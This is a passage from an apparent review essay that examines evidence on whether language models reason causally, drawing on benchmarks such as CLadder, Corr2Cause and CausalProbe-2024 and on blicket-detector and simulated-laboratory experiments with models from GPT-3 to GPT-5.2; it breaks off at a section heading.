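Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, challenge the premise that passive training can yield only associations. They point out that a system able to act when it is tested doesn't need to know the causal structure in advance if it has a strategy of changing each variable, seeing what happens, and using the results. Passive training can teach this strategy if the training data show somebody carrying it out.

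The main experiment used systems of five variables, A to E, with a new causal graph in every episode. An expert program intervened on each variable in turn, then chose the action that would raise a specified variable the most. A neural network learned to imitate the expert from recordings and took no actions of its own during training. D had no direct or indirect effect on E in any of the training systems. In the test systems, E depended mainly on D, and in the hardest of them, setting D was the best way to raise E. A network that had only memorized which variables influenced which during training would have ignored D when trying to raise E.

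The network did nearly as well as possible on these new systems after running its own experiments. Its choices also matched the best ones more closely than those of four simpler strategies did. Two of these strategies used only correlations, and another repeated whichever earlier action had produced the highest value. Another version of the task had ten variables, of which only five mattered in any episode, and the network received a list of the relevant ones. It learned to experiment on only those, even in combinations it had never seen in training.

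Lampinen and colleagues then tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. In a written game, the player had to pick the object that was unique in the one feature that counted, which could be color, shape or texture. To find out which feature counted, the player could first change objects' features and see which changes led to a reward. The prompt contained four example games in which the relevant feature was always one of the same two, and the test game used the third. Chinchilla could solve the test game, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning. The researchers had also selected the examples that worked best for the two familiar features, so the result shows what the model could do with a very good prompt.

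These results are consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem because the recordings contained interventions. As Lampinen and colleagues point out, reading a scientific paper instead of writing it does not make its data observational. The results do contradict an earlier conclusion by Willig and colleagues that "we cannot expect any sort of generalization in terms of causal prowess" from language models.

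The experiments have limits, some of which Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge. The graphs were small and had no feedback loops, and the recordings for the five-variable systems came from an expert that always experimented well, whereas published text is messier. The result also concerns systems the model can experiment on. When someone asks a language model whether a drug will help a patient, the model answers without running a trial, so it has to rely on information it already holds or information in the question.

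### Four written tests

Researchers have mostly examined those answers with written questions. The four best-known tests differ in what information they give the model. In the table, the altitude question comes from an actual test, and the others illustrate the format.

| Test | What the model receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cause-effect pairs | The names of two real variables | Altitude and temperature: which one causes the other? |
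| Corr2Cause | Correlations among variables with letters for names | A and B each correlate with C, but not with each other. Does A cause C? |
| CLadder | A causal graph and some probabilities, told as a story | Dax affects blim. Blim occurs in 30% of cases without dax and 60% of cases with it. Would producing dax make blim more likely? |
| CausalProbe-2024 | A passage based on recent news, with answers to choose from | Snow closed the airport on the day of the cup final. Why were passengers stranded? |

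In 2023 Emre Kıcıman and colleagues tested language models on the cause-effect pairs, a public collection of 108 pairs of variables with measurements for each. GPT-4 saw only the variables' names and got 97% right, better than statistical methods that used the measurements. But it may have memorized the answers, since the collection had been online for years and many of the pairs, like altitude and temperature, are textbook cases. Zečević and colleagues add that the collection's compilers do not guarantee all the answers. They also doubt that a right answer means much for one item, which pairs the week of a measurement with the protein content of a cow's milk.

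A high score on the pairs shows that a model has stored many facts about causal direction in its weights. These facts are useful, for example as a starting point for analyzing data. But each question needs only one stored fact, so the test cannot show whether the model can combine several to predict the effect of an action.

Corr2Cause removes this kind of knowledge by using letters as variable names. In the example, A and B do not correlate. They would if C caused both of them or lay between them in a chain, so A and B must both cause C, provided that there are no hidden variables and no effects that exactly cancel out. If A and B did correlate, and became independent once C was known, three structures would fit and one could not tell whether A causes C.

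When the test appeared, language models scored close to chance. *Structured Thinking Matters* (2025) reports that older models such as BERT and RoBERTa tended to deny causation in every case. Their F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the true causal claims with few false alarms, was well under 5%. After training on examples from the test, a version of RoBERTa reached 95%. Yet the best of the models trained this way lost much of their accuracy when researchers reworded the questions or renamed the variables. Renaming the variables doesn't change the causal problem, so these models had learned associations between how a question is written and its answer. This is some of the clearest evidence of an associative substitute in this literature, though it concerns models trained specially for the test.

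*Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, two models that write out long reasoning before they answer, on Corr2Cause. They did better than conventional models without special training on the test. This fits the task, which requires listing the possible causal structures and eliminating those that conflict with the correlations, because a model that has to answer immediately can't work through these steps.

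### CLadder and the reasoning models of 2026

CLadder should be a better test of causal models, because its questions cover all three of Pearl's levels. According to *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025), a program starts from a causal graph and a question, calculates the correct answer and turns the result into a short story. The original set had about 10,000 questions, all with yes-or-no answers, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy. Early language models scored only slightly above that. Some stories use nonsense words or causal relations that defy common sense, so that a model cannot rely on what it knows about the topic.

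In October 2026, Clarke, Karn and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions with the same program for *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* and found that current reasoning models regularly get more than 90% right. To see what such a score requires, they trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier with no understanding of language, on superficial features of the questions. It got 87% right, and 100% on questions about collider bias, a misleading association that arises from selecting cases by a common effect.

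The dax question shows one of the shortcuts. For nearly all questions about the average effect of an action, comparing the first two probabilities gives the correct answer, even when the question lists as many as seven. Clarke and colleagues confirmed that the graph hardly matters. When they deleted the graph, the background conditions or both, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

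They take this as evidence that the models do not reason causally, but it is stronger evidence of a weakness in the test. Without a graph, comparing the two probabilities is a sensible guess and nearly always gives the right answer on these questions, so a model that uses the graph correctly when it has one could still lose very little without it. The result of deleting all the probabilities is more troubling. Nobody could calculate the answers without them, yet the models stayed well above chance. Across this and two milder deletions, they scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Everyday knowledge may explain some of this where the story is realistic, but the models have probably also learned regularities in how the program writes its questions.

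GPT-5.2 was also sensitive to trivial changes. Clarke and colleagues ran individual questions 100 times, then removed one token at a time and ran them again. On one question, GPT-5.2 was right every time until they deleted "hard" from "hard-working", after which it was almost always wrong. On a nearly identical question with other variable names, it was right only 8% of the time. Both questions were about the overall probability of an event, so the failures show unreliable reasoning about probabilities rather than about interventions in particular.

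Clarke and colleagues favor the explanation that current models saw CLadder questions in training. The data have been public since 2023 and appear on many websites, and they cite a report that OpenAI's o4-mini produced text in the style of CLadder without being asked. Exposure would certainly help, since four openly available language models that had probably not seen the test scored between 52% and 64%, and all exceeded 94% after training on 16,000 examples. Two findings count against this explanation. Replacing ordinary nouns with nonsense words made almost no difference in the original study, and an independent comparison of reasoning tests found CLadder among those least vulnerable to shortcuts.

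If the models' skill is specific to CLadder, it should disappear on a similar test from another source. Clarke and colleagues tested leading models on CounterBench, a set of counterfactual questions about abstractly named variables. Every model scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, which is chance level and 29 to 44 points below its score on CLadder. These results are the strongest evidence in the study against a general ability to reason about counterfactuals.

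But the random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1% on CounterBench. If the language models had learned the same surface patterns, they should have gained some of the same benefit. Clarke and colleagues infer that the models rely on other features, which transfer less well. However, every language model scored within two points of 50%, so the cause could also be something about how the test poses its questions or scores the answers. Examining the models' written reasoning on CounterBench would help decide between these explanations. Until then, a score above 90% on CLadder is poor evidence that a language model has a causal model, and a score of 50% on CounterBench doesn't conclusively show that it lacks one.

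### Questions about recent events

Another way to exclude memorized answers is to ask about events after a model's training. In *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2025) built CausalProbe-2024 from material published after January 1, 2024. The training data for the four models they tested ended no later than August 2023. Each question came with a background passage and asked for a cause or an effect. A harder version included misleading causal relations among the answer choices.

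All four models did worse than on similar older tests. On the harder version, Claude 3 Opus, then one of the leading models, got less than 70% right, and the small model LLaMA 2 7B got about half right. Chi and colleagues conclude that the models mostly retrieve causal knowledge from training and cannot derive new knowledge. They argue that the news stories used everyday language, so the drop can only be due to the material being new.

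The comparison doesn't establish that, because the new questions had longer passages than the old ones, and the harder version used wrong answers meant to mislead, which would lower scores on old news too. A fair comparison would use the same procedure on stories from before and after the training cutoff. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues ran a similar comparison on medical sentences and found no difference, but their models performed at chance level throughout. High scores can also be misleading, since a question tests only reading if the passage already states or implies the answer.

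Chi and colleagues support their conclusion by noting that a language model predicts each word from earlier ones, whereas a sentence can mention an effect before its cause. But the order in which a model produces words does not limit what it can represent about the events those words describe. Chi and colleagues also allow that a model can overcome the problem after seeing the same facts phrased in many ways.

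A test based on recent news also becomes less useful as newer models train on that news. Training text from 2024 or later may include the stories behind CausalProbe-2024, so a high score from a current reasoning model would be weaker evidence of causal reasoning than the same score from Claude 3 Opus would have been.

### Questions that would tell the difference

A causal model and an associative substitute give the same answer to most of the questions in these tests. A remembered fact is enough to answer the questions about altitude and temperature, and comparing two numbers is enough for those about dax and blim.

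A better test could use pairs of questions based on the earlier example of two worlds with the same frequencies. One question would state that a hidden factor causes both dax and blim and that dax has no effect on blim. The other would state that dax causes blim and that nothing else affects both. Both would give the probability of blim as 82% with dax and 18% without, and ask whether producing dax would make blim more likely. The correct answer is no to the first and yes to the second, so a model that only compares the probabilities would answer both the same way and get exactly one right. If a pair counted as correct only when both answers were right, guessing would score only 25% on average, and comparing probabilities would score zero.

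A model that passed many such pairs, across varied graphs and wordings, would be using the graph to predict the effects of actions. It could have learned the method from statistics textbooks, as students do. But these questions state the causal structure, so they test whether a model can apply a structure it is given. To show that it can find one itself, a model has to infer it from the results of trials, as children do in experiments with a blicket detector.

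## Do models work out how a blicket detector works?

Remembered facts aren't enough to work out which objects activate a machine that an experimenter has just invented. Researchers have tested language models on such machines since 2022, always describing them in text. The first models could barely follow the task, while the best recent ones solve the standard version almost every time. The models in between failed mostly on conjunctive rules, which require two or more objects together to activate the machine, and researchers disagree about why.

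### GPT-3, PaLM and LaMDA

Kosoy, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses*, described three machines to OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. The prompt gave three example trials for a striped machine and three for a dotted one. It then listed trials of a new machine, followed by questions about which objects were blickets and whether the new machine was more like the striped one or the dotted one. In half the conditions, the examples showed that the striped machine followed a conjunctive rule and the dotted one a disjunctive rule. The models only had to read the evidence, not run their own tests.

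GPT-3 named every true blicket, but it also named between one and seven other objects, some of which belonged to the earlier machines. PaLM did not name objects from the earlier machines. Given a plain description, it answered correctly when the rule was conjunctive and made mistakes when it was disjunctive, which is the reverse of what later models did. One reported answer per condition is too little evidence to call this a bias. The researchers also trained game-playing programs from scratch on a simulated machine. After up to 120,000 training episodes, the programs had learned the rules they practiced on but did badly on rules held out from training.

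A year later, Kosoy, Reagan and colleagues (*Comparing Machines and Children*, 2023) turned twelve classic developmental experiments into text for LaMDA, another Google model. They ran each one ten times and scored the answers from 0 to 5. LaMDA averaged 4.33 on social and moral tasks and 1.34 on causal ones, its worst area. On the gear toy that Schulz and colleagues showed to preschoolers, it scored 3.42 when one gear pushed the other, but 2.02 when neither gear could spin without the other. The preschoolers did equally well on both structures, so LaMDA was probably relying on how gears usually behave.

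LaMDA scored between 0.44 and 1.12 on the blicket tasks. In pilot runs, it had cited the published blicket papers, so the researchers renamed the objects "Zerpdas". LaMDA then confidently identified a Zerpda as a bright blue wig, which is not an error in causal inference. Irrelevant answers and failed control questions both scored 0, so a low score could mean that LaMDA reasoned badly about the evidence or that it did not address the question.

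### A machine in a text adventure

*Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of the models that followed. It turns the blicket detector into a text game in which the model has to gather its own evidence. The model reads that it is in a room with a machine and several objects. At each step it can put one object on the machine or take one off, and it then learns whether the light is on. After 32 steps, or earlier if it chooses to stop, it gets the full record of the game and has to say whether each object is a blicket. A game counts as a success only if all the answers are right.

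Each task had four or eight objects, two of which were blickets. The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 3, DeepSeek-V3 and two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ. To avoid blaming the models for a poor prompt, they tried three descriptions of the task and several standard prompting methods, and reported each model's best result. Every model did worse with eight objects than with four. Models also generally did worse under conjunctive rules than under disjunctive ones, which GX-Chen and colleagues call a disjunctive bias.

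For comparison, the researchers wrote a program that always makes the move with the highest expected information gain. It starts with every possible set of blickets under either rule, which is 2⁹ = 512 hypotheses for eight objects, and eliminates those that conflict with the results. It always ended with a single hypothesis. GPT-4o nearly matched it under disjunctive rules, ending with an average of one or two hypotheses, but had about 40 left under conjunctive rules. Random moves left about 30 under disjunctive rules and 64 under conjunctive ones. DeepSeek-R1 did no better than random moves under conjunctive rules.

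How much a model learned from its tests also predicted whether it answered correctly. Across the combinations of model, prompt and rule, information gain correlated with accuracy at 0.76, compared with 0.33 for the number of different object combinations tried. Models that wrote longer answers did slightly worse. Higher reasoning settings did not help exploration either, at least in two small OpenAI models, o3-mini and o4-mini, and under conjunctive rules they made both models eliminate hypotheses more slowly.

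### Poor tests or poor inference?

A model can fail this game because it ran uninformative tests or because it misread informative ones. To separate the two, GX-Chen and colleagues gave every model the same records of eight-object games. The records came from GPT-4o's play, from random moves, and from the ideal program, which always left only one possible answer.

Under conjunctive rules, all the models answered more accurately with the ideal program's records than with GPT-4o's, so poor testing had been part of the problem. But only DeepSeek-R1 came close to a perfect score. GPT-4o still did worse on conjunctive rules than on disjunctive ones, although the records contained enough evidence to determine the answer in both cases. DeepSeek-R1 could therefore work out the structure of an unfamiliar machine from good experiments but was poor at designing them, which is the opposite of what one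 might expect from a system that merely repeats causal statements.

One of DeepSeek-R1's failed games shows how the bias can affect both steps. Objects 5 and 7 were the blickets, and the machine needed both. The model put objects 1 to 7 on one after another, and the light came on when it added object 7. Removing object 7 turned the light off, and putting it back turned the light on. The model concluded that object 7 was the only blicket, reasoning that the machine might need just one. A conjunctive rule fits these results equally well, and trying object 7 alone would have exposed the mistake. GPT-4o made a cruder error in one game, writing that an object had lit the machine by itself when the record in its prompt showed otherwise.

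GX-Chen and colleagues warn that such written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer. The experiment with shared records doesn't depend on that reasoning, so it is the stronger evidence that inference and exploration can fail separately.

### A bias shared with adults

GX-Chen and colleagues gave eight models a text version of the experiment by Lucas and colleagues, in which adults resisted conjunctive rules that four-year-olds accepted. Given evidence for a conjunctive rule, most of the models answered, as adults did, that the object corresponding to D in the original experiment was not a blicket.

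GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that models absorbed the bias from text that adults wrote, which is plausible but untested. Alternatively, single sufficient causes may really be more common in the situations people write about, and models could have learned to expect them from accurate descriptions. The researchers also acknowledge that models and adults could give matching patterns of answers without reasoning in the same way.

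If the bias is a matter of expectations, a model should do better when something forces it to take conjunctive rules seriously. The researchers tested this with a procedure in three steps:

1. The model writes a list of different hypotheses as short computer programs, each of which predicts when the light will be on.
2. The computer runs these programs on the results so far and discards any that made a wrong prediction.
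3. The model sees the surviving hypotheses and chooses a move that should disprove some of them.

The second and third steps then repeat, and the model writes new hypotheses if none survive. When the model started with enough hypotheses (the researchers tried 16, 32, 64 and 96), it explored more efficiently, and the gap between its answers on conjunctive and disjunctive rules disappeared. The model could evidently represent a conjunctive rule and choose tests relevant to it.

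But the procedure gave the model a lot of help. The instructions told it to consider only machines that need either one blicket or all of them. Ordinary code checked the hypotheses, which ruled out mistakes like GPT-4o's misreading of the record. Either kind of help could account for much of the improvement.

### GPT-5 and 306 adults

Samiei and colleagues also gave their four-object machine to six models, most of them newer. The models chose their own tests, as the most successful group of adults had, and could try any combination of objects. To succeed, a model had to name both the exact causes and the rule.

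| | Conjunctive rule | Disjunctive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who chose their tests | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

Every model did better on disjunctive rules than on conjunctive ones, but the gap varied widely. DeepSeek-reasoner solved every disjunctive game but only a third of the conjunctive games. GPT-5 solved all but two of the conjunctive games, or 92%, compared with 67% for the adults.

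The study nevertheless concludes that even strong models generally remain below "top human" performance on conjunctive rules. The top humans were six people selected because they got everything right, so no model could have been more accurate. They were also more efficient, averaging 8.5 tests, but this comparison is also with a selected group. GPT-5 averaged 10.4 tests in its successful conjunctive games, slightly fewer than the 11.2 for successful adults.

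GPT-5's lead over the average adult is less certain than the percentages suggest. There are only six ways to choose two causes from four objects, and the researchers ran each one four times per rule, with the models' randomness set to zero. If the four repeats went much the same way, the 24 games amount to little more than six separate observations. A group of people with a two-thirds success rate would solve six out of six games about 9% of the time. The safer conclusion is that GPT-5 did at least about as well as adults.

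### Are conjunctive rules harder to discover?

GX-Chen and colleagues say that conjunctive rules are not inherently harder, because their ideal program solved them just as reliably and about as quickly. Samiei and colleagues say that conjunctive rules require more tests, in which case a lower score on them could reflect the difficulty of the problem instead of a bias.

Suppose there are four objects, A to D, and only A and B are blickets. As before, the learner starts with 32 hypotheses, or five bits of uncertainty. (If no object is a blicket, the light never comes on under the disjunctive rule and is always on under the conjunctive one.) The learner first tries each object alone.

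| Test | Light and hypotheses left if the rule is conjunctive | Gain in bits | Light and hypotheses left if the rule is disjunctive | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Off, 22 | 0.54 | On, 10 | 1.68 |
| B | Off, 17 | 0.37 | On, 5 | 1.00 |
| C | Off, 14 | 0.28 | Off, 2 | 1.32 |
| D | Off, 12 | 0.22 | Off, 1 | 1.00 |
| A and B | On, 1 | 3.58 | Not needed | |

Four tests are enough to work out the disjunctive machine. On the conjunctive machine, the same four tests leave 12 hypotheses, and the learner still has to find the right pair. The table is based on a lucky guess, but a learner who tried the six pairs in random order would need three or four more tests on average. Samiei and colleagues observed this pattern in adults, who averaged 9.6 tests under conjunctive rules and 6.4 under disjunctive ones.

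Now suppose the learner starts by testing A and B together. The light comes on under either rule, which leaves 16 hypotheses. If the rule is conjunctive, the light then stays off for A alone, leaving six hypotheses, and for B alone, leaving one. These three tests provide all five bits. Three tests can also identify the disjunctive machine. The light stays off for C and D together, then comes on for B, C and D, and then for A, C and D, which leaves one hypothesis.

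These two sequences are mirror images. A conjunctive machine lights up exactly when every blicket is on it, and a disjunctive machine stays dark exactly when every blicket is off it. Swapping "on" with "off" and "lit" with "dark" turns one rule into the other. So any method of identifying a conjunctive machine has an equally quick counterpart for the corresponding disjunctive one, provided that the learner can test any combination and considers all 32 hypotheses equally likely. GX-Chen and colleagues are right about the ideal learner. In their eight-object game, where only one object moves at a time, the ideal program took an average of 12.7 moves under conjunctive rules and 14.6 under disjunctive ones, a small difference given how much individual games varied.

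Conjunctive rules take longer to work out for a learner who starts by testing single objects, as people and the stronger models tended to do. Samiei and colleagues attribute the extra tests to ambiguity, because a pair that lights the machine is more ambiguous than a single object that does. But that compares two different tests, and a successful pair is just as ambiguous when the rule is disjunctive.

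Testing objects one by one is a natural way to start for a learner who expects a disjunctive rule, under which one blicket is enough to activate the detector. The expected information gain of a test is the average gain over its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. If all 32 hypotheses are equally likely, testing a pair of objects has a higher expected gain (1 bit) than testing a single object (0.90 bits). If the learner is certain that the rule is disjunctive, only 16 hypotheses remain, and a single object has the higher expected gain, with 1 bit compared to 0.81 for a pair.

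Testing objects one at a time becomes inefficient after the first failure. Once A has failed alone, a learner who takes both rules seriously can expect to learn the most by leaving A on the machine and adding two more objects. The expected gain is 0.99 bits, compared with 0.77 for trying B alone. Samiei and colleagues report that average adults facing a conjunctive rule moved gradually from one object to two, while the most successful adults quickly turned to larger combinations. GPT-5 adjusted its tests in a partly similar way.

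This arithmetic weakens one of the arguments for a disjunctive bias. GX-Chen and colleagues found that models explored less when the rule was disjunctive, while four-year-olds in an earlier study explored equally under both rules, and they took this difference as a sign of bias. But a model that tests objects one at a time will work out a disjunctive machine sooner, so it has good reason to stop. The errors models made with ideal evidence support the bias claim better, because that evidence had already ruled out every wrong answer.

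### Looking for confirmation

A learner can also explore badly by testing only cases that should work if its current guess is right. The psychologist Peter Wason studied this in 1960 by telling people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and asking them to discover it by proposing other triples. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Many people guessed a narrower rule and kept proposing triples that fitted it, so they were told "yes" every time and learned little.

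In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models a version of this task with many different rules. All eleven proposed more triples that fitted their own guess about the rule than triples that the guess ruled out, in some cases by seven to one. Success rates ranged from 6% for a small Qwen3 model to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models that more often tested triples that their guess ruled out also tended to find the rule more often.

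Prompts based on methods that help people also helped the models. One told the model to take a property of its last triple and propose a triple with the opposite property. This prompt and a similar one raised the average success rate from 42% to 56% among models that reason before answering. Switching on reasoning made the Qwen3 models more successful but did not make them test against their guesses more often. In *DERELAB* (2026), however, reasoning reduced confirmation bias in how models revise their beliefs after reading evidence.

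Jhaveri and colleagues then tested nine model settings on 192 blicket games with four or eight objects and two or three blickets. Besides conjunctive and disjunctive rules, they included an exclusive-or rule, under which a second blicket can switch the machine off again. Success rates ranged from 11% for the smallest Qwen3 model, without reasoning, to 80% for QwQ. The "opposites" prompt raised the largest Qwen3 model's success rate from 57% to 86% when it reasoned first, but lowered it from 64% to 56% when it answered at once. Models that had practiced thinking in opposites on the number task also did better on blickets without the prompt, though not as well as with it, so some of what they had learned was evidently a general way of testing hypotheses.

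The measure of bias has two weaknesses, though. First, testing cases that should work is not always a mistake. If the true rule is narrower than the learner thinks, such a test can fail and disprove the guess. The researchers grant this and note that their number rules were generally broad. Second, on the blicket task, the measure depends on the model's guess. If a model thinks that A and B must both be present, it expects 12 of the 16 combinations of four objects to leave the light off. If it thinks that either is enough, it expects only four to do so. A model that has come close to a conjunctive rule will therefore appear less biased even if it picks its tests at random, which may explain part of the correlation between low bias and success.

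### Machines that break their own rule

In the studies so far, the rule stays the same throughout a game. Alderete and colleagues used the blicket detector to evaluate their own company's scaffolding, which is software that structures a model's work and adds instructions along the way. They also tested a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, without the scaffolding. On ordinary conjunctive and disjunctive machines, it identified the objects and the rule correctly in every game and showed no sign of a disjunctive bias. This test was easier than the eight-object text game because the instructions named both kinds of rule and there were at most five objects.

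In the harder version, the machine at first lit up only with A and B together. After three successes, the rule silently changed so that C alone would light it. The instructions included no warning that a rule could change. Without scaffolding, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the correct final answer in 96 of 110 games. In 12 of its 14 failures, it triggered the change with its last successful test and then answered without testing again. It kept testing after the change in 81 games and found the new rule in 79 of them.

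The model did less well when the new rule required C, D and E together. It found that rule in 22 of the 30 games in which it saw evidence of the change, and in all eight failures it named all five objects as blickets. It had detected that the old rule no longer worked, but had not removed objects one at a time to find out which were unnecessary. With scaffolding that included instructions to test objects singly, then in combination, and to review hypotheses before answering, the success rate in such games rose from 73% to 94%.

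A second layer of software checked for particular surprises and, when an established rule stopped working, told the model that the rule appeared to have changed. The researchers compare this layer to an overhypothesis. But they wrote it with the possible surprises in mind, so the idea that rules can change came from them, not the model. The layer's main effect was to stop the model from answering too early. For the simpler change, the full scaffolding raised accuracy only from 87% to 89%. After seeing some of the results, the researchers decided to count games with later evidence separately from games without it, though they then applied this division throughout.

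Other changes to the machine remained difficult with or without scaffolding. When the right objects worked only 70% of the time, accuracy was 73–77%. When the order of the objects mattered, results depended heavily on the setup. They were near perfect in one series of games, but the unscaffolded model succeeded only 20% of the time in another.

### What solving the machine requires

A learner can identify the blickets without knowing how they combine. Suppose a learner tries all 16 combinations of four objects on a machine whose blickets are A and B. If the machine is conjunctive, the light comes on in half of the combinations with A and none of those without it. If it is disjunctive, the light comes on in all of the combinations with A and half of those without it. Under either rule, adding A or B raises the proportion by one half, while adding C or D makes no difference. A learner who compared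 only these differences would find both blickets but couldn't tell which rule applies.

A learner with enough evidence can therefore do well on a quiz about which objects are blickets, like the one in the text game, just by counting. Asking for the rule as well is stricter, although a model given two options can guess. Asking about a combination that the learner has not tried would be better still. *REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of puzzles for training reasoning models, contains automatically generated blicket problems of roughly this form, with "undetermined" as a third possible answer. Developers can train models on such puzzles, so a recent model's high score may partly reflect practice on the task itself. That practice would not make the inference less correct, but the score would be weaker evidence of how the model handles an unfamiliar kind of device.

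Written questions can also be too easy. In *BABYREASONINGBENCH*, Dhole (2026) gave 11 multiple-choice questions about blickets to two tiny language models, trained on 10 million and 100 million words of text such as speech to children. They got seven and eight right. With so few questions, the scores may be partly luck, but models this small are unlikely to do much causal reasoning, which suggests that the questions don't require much. Dhole regards most of the tasks as trivial for leading models. The interactive games are more demanding because the model has to decide what to test and when it has enough evidence.

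The results for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 count against the view that models can only repeat causal facts from their training text, because the answer to each game was in the results of the model's own interventions. Both models are older than the leading ones of December 2026, and neither study repeated the eight-object version, on which the earlier models had done worst.

The failures are harder to interpret. DeepSeek-R1 usually drew the right conclusion from good evidence, so its poor results in the full game do not show that it lacked a causal model of the machine. GPT-4o failed even with good evidence, but its errors, like those of adults, could come from a strong expectation that one cause is enough. They could also come from an inability to represent two causes acting together, and we cannot tell which from the failures alone.

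Even a perfect score leaves much of causal reasoning untested. The player places the objects itself, so no hidden factor can create a misleading association between an object and the light, and the player never has to distinguish seeing from doing. The objects are also always the causes and the light is always the effect, so the player never has to find out which of two events causes the other, or whether one acts through a third.

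## When models choose their own experiments, do they recover the mechanism?

In most real systems, unlike in the blicket games, some causes act through others. In 2026, several research groups built tests with such indirect causes for language-model agents, which are models that act over many turns, for example by running experiments or writing code. In most of these tests, a program generates a random causal model and hides it from the agent. The variables have meaningless names, or realistic names with roles assigned at random, so the agent can't answer from memory.

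### Direct and total effects

Suppose A affects B, and B affects an outcome Y, but A has no other influence on Y:

B = 2A + noise
Y = 3B + noise

If an experimenter raises A by one unit and lets everything else respond, B rises by 2 and Y by 6 on average, so the total effect of A on Y is 6. Someone who took this as proof of a direct link would wrongly draw an arrow from A to Y. In a controlled experiment that changes A while holding B fixed, Y stays the same on average, so A's direct effect is zero.

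An uncontrolled experiment can also miss a direct cause. Suppose A also has a direct effect of −6, so that Y = 3B − 6A + noise. The total effect of A on Y is the sum over all paths from A to Y, with the coefficients along each path multiplied together: 2 × 3 − 6 = 0. The uncontrolled experiment now shows no effect, although A is a direct cause. Exact cancellation is rare, but partial cancellation can easily hide a cause in noisy data.

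Both effects are real, but deciding whether to change A requires the total effect, while drawing the causal graph requires the direct one. In a linear system like this, an experimenter who measures everything can also get the direct effect from two uncontrolled experiments. In the first version, changing A raises B by 2 and Y by 6, and changing B raises Y by 3. The path through B therefore accounts for all of A's effect on Y (2 × 3 = 6), so the direct effect is zero.

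### Two crystals

*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in a simulated laboratory with two crystals. Each crystal has a resonance frequency and other properties such as temperature and conductivity. The same hidden equations govern both crystals, but their properties have different values. After receiving some earlier measurements, the agent experiments on the first crystal. It then has to calculate the resonance frequency of the second, whose other properties it can read.

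The experiments shift a property instead of fixing its value. Suppose a crystal's temperature has a base value of 10 and pressure adds 30, for a total of 40. If the agent asks for a temperature of 50, the laboratory changes the base value to 50 and pressure still adds 30, so the temperature reaches 80. An intervention in Pearl's sense would hold the temperature at 50 and remove the influence of pressure. A shift is still informative, because it changes the properties that temperature affects and no others. The instructions explained this to the agents.

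At every step the agent also records a hypothesis, consisting of a list of causal arrows and an equation for the frequency. Yang and colleagues scored this hypothesis separately from the prediction. Precision is the share of the listed arrows that are correct, recall is the share of the true arrows that the agent listed, and F1 combines the two. GPT-5.2, at a high reasoning setting, got these results on systems of six variables:

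| Evidence | Correct predictions | Precision | Recall | F1, all arrows | F1, arrows into frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 observations | 90% | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| 20 observations | 92% | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| 5 observations, up to 20 interventions | 80% | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Up to 20 interventions | 82% | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.38 |

Yang and colleagues compare the second and third rows and conclude that an agent can predict well without recovering the mechanism. The last column supports a milder conclusion, that an agent can predict well without recovering all of the mechanism. The second crystal's frequency depends only on its direct causes, all of which the agent can read, so the agent needs the equation for frequency but not the equations that connect the other properties. GPT-5.2 found the frequency equation, including its coefficients, from observations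 alone. It left out most of the other arrows, but almost all the arrows it listed were correct, so its F1 of 0.47 mostly reflects omissions rather than errors. Leaving those arrows out may even have been right, since observations often cannot show which of two properties affects the other.

GPT-5.2 had recovered part of a causal model, but not enough to predict the effect of every action. Suppose the frequency is 20 + 2 × temperature + conductivity, and each extra degree also raises conductivity by 3. Someone who knows only the frequency equation can calculate the second crystal's frequency perfectly from its temperature and conductivity. But they might predict that heating the crystal by one degree would raise its frequency by 2, when it would actually rise by 5. The agents never had to predict the effect of changing the second crystal, so we can learn little from their accuracy about whether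 they could.

A correct equation also doesn't show how the agent found it. The instructions told agents to reason causally and not to fit a curve to the data, but nothing enforced this. In the main version of the test, no hidden factor disturbs the frequency and the frequency affects nothing else, so fitting a curve can produce the same equation as causal reasoning.

Comparing the first and third rows is fairer, because the agent had the same number of observations in both. Interventions raised F1 from 0.47 to 0.80, mostly by revealing how the other properties affect one another. Correct predictions fell from 90% to 80%, but that is a difference of about five systems if each condition had 50, so it could be due to chance.

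The fourth row probably understates what GPT-5.2 knew. On four-variable systems with at most three interventions and no earlier observations, it predicted every frequency correctly, but its recorded equations scored 0.34. It could not have calculated all those answers from those equations, so the record must be incomplete. Low scores for the recorded mechanism are therefore weak evidence that the model had no better one.

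Other failures were clearer. On seven-variable systems, GPT-5.2 predicted only 64% of the frequencies correctly, even with both kinds of evidence. The smaller GPT-5-mini predicted 48% correctly on four variables. It typically stopped with about half of its experiments unused, and its failed hypotheses often contradicted data it already had. Having it check its hypothesis against the data before answering raised its accuracy to 60%, so in some of its failures it had enough evidence to reject its hypothesis but had not used it.

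### Experiments without controls

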